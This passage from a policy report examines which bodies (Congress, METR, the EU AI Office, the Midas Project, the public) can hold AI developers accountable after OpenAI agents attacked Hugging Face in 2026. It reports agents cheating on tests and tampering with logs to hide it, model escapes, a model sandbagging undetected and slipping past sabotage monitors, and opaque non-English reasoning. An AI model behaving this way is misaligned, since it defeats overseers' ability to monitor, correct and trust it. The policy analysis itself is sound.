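The panel concluded that stopping the July incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. That is a sound warning against the mistake NASA's engineers made when they treated each safe return as evidence about the next flight. But a government can't learn from it how likely a worse incident is or how much to spend on preventing one.

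### Can publication make up for a lack of power?

Gyges argues that reviewers who need a company's permission are not a meaningful check on it, and that calling them supervisors does harm by making a real regulator seem unnecessary. Amodei invited the comparison by citing bank supervisors, but a bank can't send its supervisors away for asking about the wrong thing.

The assessment of Anthropic supports much of this. Within weeks of Gyges writing in September, the company had dropped one of METR's checks and cut most of its best evidence. The British institute is more secure because a company cannot abolish it, but it too relies on developers for early access to models. The UN panel needs nobody's permission to publish, and presumably for the same reason it has to work mostly with what others have disclosed. Of the three bodies, METR saw the most private company data and depended most on the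 company's goodwill.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that even a fully independent auditor would face. Accountants check a company's books against settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores on safety benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to game them. Cotra therefore thinks it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants companies to make the evidence public first so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. On that view, the redactions in November did more harm than the terms of access, because they kept the evidence from everyone who might have found a mistake in METR's reasoning.

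The best reply to Gyges is that experts who cannot punish developers can still influence the forums that can. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later. METR also gives technical help to the EU AI Office, which can fine a company for a misleading answer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's estimate soon led forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to reconsider their predictions.

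Forecasters can't make Anthropic do anything. A regulator may have the power to demand documents, but it also needs to know which documents exist. Before METR's review, the public could not have known that the private version of Anthropic's August report was less certain than the published one. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. To decide what to ask for, a congressional committee could use METR's table of the evidence that METR could not describe.

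## Legislatures after the attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress mostly responded by writing letters. Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and make executives testify, which METR cannot do, and Congress as a whole can change the law. Elected politicians have to use these powers to hold OpenAI accountable because voters never delegated any power to the company.

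### Questions without a subpoena

AI companies were willing to talk to Congress before the attack. In June a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified about cybersecurity to a House subcommittee (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, *AI cybersecurity leaders stress the need for US leadership*). They testified under oath (transcript in Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). At about the same time, Sam Altman was urging lawmakers not to require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

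On 10 August House Democrats asked for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer under oath. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, describes three letters from Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In one, he asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold the hearings. In the other two, he put 23 questions to the companies, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Democrats are the minority in the House, so they can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson and his committee chairs could, but he had met Altman in June and talked afterwards of a light-touch framework.

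Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had more leverage because his party controls the Senate. In September Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over a wide range of documents (Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and he complained that the company had redacted important details from its report.

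Hawley's letter, dated 9 September, also took up a new claim about catastrophic risk. The day before, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed there, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hawley cited such warnings as a reason to investigate, but he did not ask Altman for OpenAI's own estimate, at least in the passages that reporters quoted. He ended by asking, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

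Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI answered the 16 questions.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. He said he had invited Altman, who declined (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed an accord with President Trump. As far as is publicly known, no committee has subpoenaed a developer over the attack, so Altman could stay away without penalty.

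None of the five witnesses came from a frontier developer. News reports do not mention an oath, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a federal crime even without one. Altman's absence mattered more than whether the witnesses were sworn in. The senators discussed OpenAI's conduct without hearing from OpenAI, so the middle stage of accountability, in which the forum questions the actor, never took place.

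### What the witnesses told the senators

Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the fullest account of the attack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the Hugging Face hack "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

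His testimony bears on whether OpenAI should have reported the attack under California's SB 53, which covers some cases of models deceiving their developers. Agents that tamper with logs to hide their cheating seem to count as deceptive, but it is still debatable whether they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spoke to the senators about the risk of catastrophe. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said developers might fully automate AI research within two years. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He knew of no reliable way to monitor such a system.

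Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was less dramatic. An AI system had helped someone attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, by rapidly trying thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Both men may be right, but they were describing different dangers. Money and staff for small utilities would reduce the danger Gaudette described, but not the danger from a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

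Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted strict liability where an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. The developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Hawley liked the idea, summarizing it as "if you break it, you pay for it". A judge would not have to work out how likely the harm had been or what a precaution would have cost, which is the hardest part of California's case. But strict liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company that did $5 trillion of damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, so the threat of liability can't make it careful enough.

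### Changing the rules

Ohm was asking for something only a legislature can give. Courts apply existing law, and the EU's AI Office has to argue around the AI Act's exemption for testing. Legislators can close a gap like that, and on 21 August OpenAI asked California's legislators to close one.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but now wanted the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet this definition, which does not require anyone to be hurt. The definition would not cover the administrator-level access that OpenAI's agents also gained to the company's own systems,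 because no third party was involved. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal controls, but that would not in itself require developers to tell the state when those controls fail.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to ask. Fifteen states had demanded an explanation less than three weeks earlier, and a rule for everyone would also bind Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar escapes. These motives don't make the amendment a bad one, but the timing made it hard to pass. California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in even-numbered years, which left ten days. There is no sign that lawmakers amended SB 53 in that time, and a new legislature convenes on 7 December.

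In Washington, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent regulator. Their bill would have an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

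Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day. Mills repeats the wrong date for the EU's first requests, so this figure may be wrong too. If it is right, a violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53.

In other ways the bill looks softer. It allows 30 days to report an incident, twice as long as SB 53 does. It requires access to models 45 days before release but gives no power to block the release. That access could also come too late to prevent an accident like July's, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Whether the bill could prevent such an accident would depend largely on whether the board's security standards covered testing.

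Warner tried to pass the bill on 29 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. He objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He was working on his own bill on catastrophic AI risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. OpenAI was the developer most supportive of bipartisan talks in Cruz's committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

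Warner and Cruz disagreed more about who should judge the danger than about whether it is real. Cruz has a point about discretion, since a board that both writes and enforces the standards would hold a lot of power. But in the collider cases, courts reached the question of danger less often than any other forum, and judges would need considerable technical help to do better with AI.

Congress can also remove forums to which developers answer. Cruz wants federal standards to address what he called a "patchwork" of state laws. Mills describes a House draft from June that would override state laws on AI development for three years, though states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. SB 53 largely regulates development. If Congress passed that draft without adding federal safety rules, developers would answer to fewer forums than before the attack.

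### Deciding how much risk to accept

When Judge Gillmor dismissed the lawsuit over CERN's collider, she left policy disagreements to the political process. A legislature can decide how much danger the public should bear, and Congress has occasionally used a number to do so. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its limits on an industry's toxic emissions if those emissions still expose any person to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

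No AI proposal before Congress is known to set a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer has to stop. SB 53 defines how many deaths make a catastrophe but sets no such limit. The Schatz-Warner bill would apparently leave the limit to the board. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Casar came closest to deciding it themselves, with a bill that would ban the development of "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Their bill amounts to a judgement that the present risk is too high, whatever its size.

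At the September hearing, senators argued mainly about the downsides of caution. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the US did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Intelligence agencies could help answer the factual question of what China would do, but voters can fairly expect their representatives to decide whether to accept a greater risk of an accident in exchange for staying ahead.

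Legislators don't always have the last word on it. California's legislature had already chosen a stricter law in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

### Developers who ask for rules

Some of the pressure on Congress has come from employees of AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

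In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

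The power to block training goes well beyond the powers of the other forums. It would let a government act before there was a dangerous model that could escape or be stolen. But officials would have to predict what a model could do before anybody had tested it, presumably from the results of earlier models and the developer's own forecasts. Anthropic redacted these kinds of records from METR's assessment.

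David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gains control of its regulator or gets rules written to suit itself. This happened with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for four decades from 1938 and let no new airline join the major carriers. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a newcomer can't, and an AI regulator would have to recruit from the small community that already staffs the companies and METR.

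Some parts of Amodei's plan fit the charge better than others. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading developer most, since its rivals could use the time to catch up, and Anthropic was the leader in November. Rules that apply only to frontier developers also spare small companies. The power to block training is more worrying, because a government on good terms with the established companies could use it against a challenger. Congress could reduce that danger by making officials publish their reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court.

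Supporters of a law also argue that companies can't do this by themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each developer can slow its own work but not the others', so each goes faster than it thinks wise. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this, since it chose 14 days when it voluntarily adopted a waiting period at the end of November. A sceptic could answer that nothing stopped it from choosing 60. But the sceptic would also have to explain why capture is a reason to prefer self-regulation, under which companies don't need to capture anyone.

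### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September it still had not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

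On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The controls should also monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and keep it from hacking, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

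Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to watch over the enterprise, and that he would name somebody to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

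This is political accountability of a sort, because the companies made their promises to an elected president, who could push for a law if they broke them. The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". But the auditor's report goes to the company's directors, and the published accounts mention no requirement that they share it with Trump, Congress or the public. When its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release. Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety above their share price.

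The promises could still have legal consequences that Trump did not mention. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with wrongdoers. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which, like state attorneys general, can act against companies that deceive the public. If a company publicly promised to hire an independent auditor and then didn't, a state could bring the same kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI. The promise of "robust" controls would be harder to enforce, as it is in that case.

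Congress treated the accord mainly as a reason to wait. Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, praised the companies' principles and promised "steady hands at the wheel", but did not promise legislation. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue after the November election. In December, AI leaders were still pleading for a law.

### Who advises the lawmakers

Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that AI models are too complex for outsiders to get into. This was too pessimistic, since METR was inside Anthropic at the time, but lawmakers do have trouble judging such complex technology. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to help with this, and the office wrote about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and it set out options without telling Congress which to choose.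 A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year, and also cut House committee staff by about a third.

Two older bodies took over parts of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Neither is equipped to test a frontier model.

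There are few good measurements of lawmakers' technical staff. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, about four in five senior staff called access to nonpartisan expertise within Congress very important, but only about a quarter were very satisfied with it. The survey is old and covered expertise on every subject, so it is weak evidence of how many people on Capitol Hill could understand a safety evaluation.

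At the September hearing, senators relied on experts for the technical knowledge they lacked. Gallego did not need a computer science degree to ask a good question, and Hobbhahn could answer it. But Painter knew so much about the attack because OpenAI had let METR investigate it, and Hawley complained that the investigators had seen too little. A subpoena for OpenAI's records would have given the experts more information and made Congress less dependent on what the company chose to disclose.

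Ignorance was not the main reason Congress failed to act. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little in response. Johnson dismissed an earlier House report as "rendered obsolete" by newer technology. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress shouldn't act, yet his bill failed because of a dispute over who would get the power.

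After vetoing the stricter bill, Newsom asked a group led by academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for recommendations. Their 2025 report influenced SB 53, which California passed that year. The law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, at least as the state interprets it. Better advisers might have foreseen that case, but they couldn't have foreseen every later one. A board like the one Schatz and Warner proposed could change its standards without waiting for another law.

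## A watchdog's complaint and the public as judge

SB 53 may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it does require OpenAI to publish and follow a safety framework. Anyone can therefore compare the framework with what the company publishes about each new model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did so in September 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

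### The missing risk tiers

The accusation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy it issued in May to comply with SB 53. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The company defined three tiers of increasing capability for every category except manipulation.

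Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then made three major releases without assigning a tier in any category: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published a system card for each, a long document about how it had tested the model, but did not mention the tiers in any of them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules and requires only that it follow them.

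OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

For cyberattacks, this is a good answer. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in the older policy, and the definition of that level is almost identical to that of Tier 3 in the new one. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Readers therefore lose little by not seeing a Tier 3 rating. But the older policy does not assess loss of control, as the Midas Project objected. It does track whether a model can improve AI systems, which is only one way people might lose control.

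### How firm was the promise?

OpenAI could also defend itself by pointing to the wording of its framework. The company wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It called the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those about AI self-improvement. It also said that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". It did not plainly promise to publish a loss-of-control tier in every system card, although the press coverage gives that impression.

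Other passages support the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting any remaining risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, in its report on a new model, the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI reviewed Astra's loss-of-control tier, it should have published a summary. If it didn't, it would have to explain why a review was not appropriate or practicable for a model it released six weeks after disclosing that its agents had escaped.

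The tiers are specific enough that a missing one matters:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but not at the level of a human expert | Only in narrow tests that push it to deceive |
| 2 | Match a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

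OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. That looks close to Tier 2, although Tier 2 requires a model to do so reliably. More reassuringly, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

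OpenAI therefore published a good deal about loss of control. Assigning a tier would have committed it to a conclusion that outsiders could have challenged using the evidence in the same document. The company changed the card several times in September, but its change log up to the 29th records no added tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still sorts the model's tracked capabilities by the older policy's categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

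### Earlier complaints

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that the Preparedness Framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

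*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

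The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, as it was at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch. If the tests can't settle whether a model is autonomous, somebody has to decide whether to add the safeguards anyway. OpenAI decided in its own favour and explained its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the model. The February complaint seems weaker than the one in September because it depends on a measurement that nobody could make well, whereas in September the group only had to show that something was absent.

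In July Johnston told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" of the Preparedness Framework, the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the Critical level, for which OpenAI prescribes safeguards before development may continue. Soon after the attack, OpenAI decided that Astra might deserve that rating, and it gave Astra the rating in September. Johnston's reading was evidently plausible, though Astra's rating doesn't prove that the models in the July test had reached the same level.

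An outside group could make all these complaints because OpenAI had published both the rules and the test results. But everything the Midas Project knew about Astra's tests came from the company, so it could spot a gap in a document but couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous. This kind of scrutiny also gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules, since it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise to do what is "appropriate". OpenAI can also change the rules, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

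### Who can act on the complaint

The Midas Project can't enforce SB 53 itself because only the attorney general can seek penalties, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. Three releases would cost OpenAI at most $3 million if a court counted each as one violation.

The group might also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but it would have to show a loss of its own. A watchdog would have difficulty counting its employees' time as a loss, because reading companies' safety documents is already their job. The EU's AI Act does not help much either, because it gives a formal right to complain about a general-purpose model to the businesses that build products on it, but not to campaign groups.

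Like the coalition that petitioned over OpenAI's restructuring, the group can therefore only ask the attorney general to act. In February Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When the office announced its subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September, it said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta is not known to have brought a case over the missing tiers. His November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies, but that accusation concerns the testing that led to the attack.

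OpenAI has had more power to question the Midas Project than the other way round. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Johnston said the company had subpoenaed him and his group. OpenAI's lawyers could demand documents from outsiders as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and the company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

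In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for wrongdoing by agencies, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain. Groups like the Midas Project can raise such alarms. Relying on them takes legislators less work than patrolling and often works well, because the people who complain know where to look. But fire alarms depend on somebody with power responding, and Bonta doesn't have to respond to the Midas Project or give a reason for not doing so.

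### Is the public a forum?

Many people besides one nonprofit read what OpenAI publishes, but Bovens doubted that the public could be an accountability forum in the full sense, and his definition shows why. The public has no membership list, no meetings and nobody entitled to speak for it. It can't call a company back when an answer is incomplete. Fortune's reporters got a short statement from OpenAI, but readers of the article had no right to ask whether the company had reviewed Astra's loss-of-control tier. The public also can't impose a penalty as a body, though individuals can stop using a product or vote for a stricter politician.

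The Midas Project overcomes the first of these problems because it is an identifiable body that can read, question and reach a verdict. But it still has no right to an answer, and it appointed itself. Its staff may be correct about OpenAI without representing anybody, and the public also includes people who want the company to release models faster.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) start from this disagreement in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They argue that because the public interest has no settled definition, people outside a company need ways to challenge the company's version of it. For that, people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and outsiders must have information from independent sources. The Midas Project shows that people can organise, but it had no independent information about Astra. Nor was power divided, since OpenAI wrote the rules, interpreted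 them and decided whether it had followed them.

### A board answerable to the public

In Just Security's 2026 article *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board proposed filling this gap with independent boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. These would act as a counterweight to companies and governments, "answerable only to the public interest". The article gives reasons to distrust both. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or release models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments made no sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Governments have used child safety and disinformation as grounds for blocking whole platforms.

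The author uses Meta's board as a working example. It has 21 members from around the world and reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its rulings on individual cases are binding. For instance, when Meta took down a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, the board overruled it and Meta complied. The board's broader recommendations are not binding, but it publishes how Meta responds to them.

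The author acknowledges the board's weaknesses. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only company that pays for the board, through a trust. An AI board should choose its own members from open nominations and get its money from an industry-wide fund. It should also be able to examine risks before anyone is harmed, and its decisions should bind the developer.

Unlike the public, such a board would have a defined membership and a right to ask questions. It would suit the Midas Project's complaint well. The group could submit its evidence, OpenAI would have to reply, and the board could order the company to publish a tier, which would be almost no burden.

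Whether to release a model is a much harder test. Meta loses little by restoring a video, whereas OpenAI could lose a great deal of business by holding back Astra. Meta also hasn't given its board power over decisions of that size. The author publicly criticised Meta for retreating from content moderation, but the board could only advise against it. Anthropic's pledge is also awkward for the proposal, because a company that drops a promise when competitors pull ahead could drop a board for the same reason. A law could prevent this, but that would mean depending on the governments that the author distrusts.

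A second difficulty is that a board "answerable only to the public interest" answers to no one who can make its members explain a decision or remove those who decide badly. To be accountable on Bovens's definition, the board would need a forum of its own. The suggested measures, such as reporting to shareholders and publishing decisions in plain language, would make the board more open but wouldn't let the public replace it.

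### What the polls measure

Opinion polls at least record what people outside the companies think. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which reports that figure, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

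The 73% is the share of respondents who said they were very or somewhat concerned, so it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A person can be very concerned about an unlikely event if it is bad enough. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 and someone who puts it at one in five could both truthfully answer "very concerned".

An older study shows how far people's concern about a risk can diverge from the harm they expect. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Both groups rated nuclear power the riskiest, yet they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were thinking of the worst year, and of a danger they hadn't chosen and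 couldn't control. Giving weight to these things isn't irrational, but it makes their ratings a poor guide to how often reactors fail.

The public's concern about AI is not independent evidence either, because most people have learned about the danger from researchers, company executives and news of incidents like the July attack. A forum that has already heard the researchers learns nothing more about the probability of a catastrophe from hearing that 73% of the public found their warnings worrying.

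Concern is much better evidence about what risks people are willing to accept. Experts have no special authority on that question, and the respondents are among those who would bear the consequences. If nearly two-thirds of adults think development is too fast, a politician can't easily claim that the public has consented to the present pace. But the AP-NORC question, as reported, didn't include any drawbacks of slowing down. Some of the 64% might change their minds if it meant waiting longer for a cancer drug or letting China take the lead. Cohen and Suzor add that a majority's preference is not the same as the public interest, because a majority may overlook a threat mainly to a marginalised group.

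### Asking people who have heard the evidence

A pollster may reach people who have never thought about AI. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a sample of the population, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and ask them the same questions before and after. Citizens' assemblies work similarly but usually end with joint recommendations.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on generative AI in October 2023. They recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with samples meant to reflect each country's population. The participants read briefing materials with arguments for and against various proposals, discussed the proposals online in small groups and questioned experts. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact. Most participants also accepted chatbots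 that behave like humans or draw on past conversations, as long as users know about it.

These are sensible conclusions about chatbots, but we can learn little from them about how much catastrophic risk people would accept. Meta set the topic, how chatbots should treat their users, and had no duty to adopt the results.

Anthropic had a similar freedom when it invited about 1,000 Americans, who received no expert briefings, to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. It trained an experimental model on the result and later added one of the participants' principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for a commercial model. Cohen and Suzor warn that companies tend to consult people quickly and on narrow questions, and may leave out whatever would disrupt their business. Neither company asked its participants whether it should build a more powerful model.

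A government can give an assembly more weight. The Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, with 99 randomly chosen members and a judge in the chair. The assembly couldn't change the law, but parliament required the government to respond to every recommendation. The assembly called for looser abortion laws, the government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

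An assembly on AI with the same standing could consider what the AP-NORC poll left open. For example, its members could decide how many months' delay in new medicines they would accept to halve a given risk of catastrophe. Someone else would have to tell them how large that risk was and whether the delay would halve it.

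## Which forum is fit to judge a catastrophic-risk claim

A citizens' assembly on AI would have to ask others how large the danger is. The table compares the forums that the assembly or a government might consult.

| Forum | Access to evidence | Technical expertise | Independence from the developer | Authority to judge the danger | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's safety group | Complete | Very high | Low | None outside CERN | Nothing; it advises CERN |
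| OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee | The company's safety information | Some; members are part-time | Low | Over OpenAI's own releases | A halt to a release |
| METR | Internal data, with the company's consent | High | No fees, but close personal ties | None | Publicity |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers volunteer | High | High | None over developers | Publicity, advice to ministers |
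| EU AI Office | Documents and models on demand | About 40 safety staff and a panel of 60 | High, though the Commission also promotes industry | Wide for models on the EU market, disputed for tests | Fines, restrictions, recalls |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas that a judge can enforce | Little | High | Little without a judge | Lawsuits, settlements |
| Courts | Whatever a judge orders the parties to disclose | Borrowed from witnesses | High | Only as far as the claim requires | Injunctions, damages, penalties |
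| Congress | Subpoenas, so far unused | Little | High, though companies lobby it | Widest; it can set the acceptable risk | New laws |
| The Midas Project | Published documents | Some | High | None | Complaints, publicity |

Few forums have both the technical knowledge to judge a catastrophic-risk claim and the power to act on it. CERN's physicists understood the collider better than anyone, and METR's staff have seen Anthropic's internal data, but neither group can order anyone to act. Congress can pass almost any law but has no laboratory to test such a claim. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both knowledge and power.

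Nearly every forum also relies on evidence that the developer produced. A subpoena obtains more of that evidence than a request does, but it cannot obtain results from tests that were never run. Only the AI Office has an explicit power to test a model against the developer's wishes. Independence from the company also limits access to information. The Midas Project is independent of OpenAI but knows only what OpenAI publishes.

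No forum with authority over a developer has yet ruled on whether a particular model could cause a catastrophe. One view is that such a forum should find the right experts and accept their answer.

### Should experts settle it?

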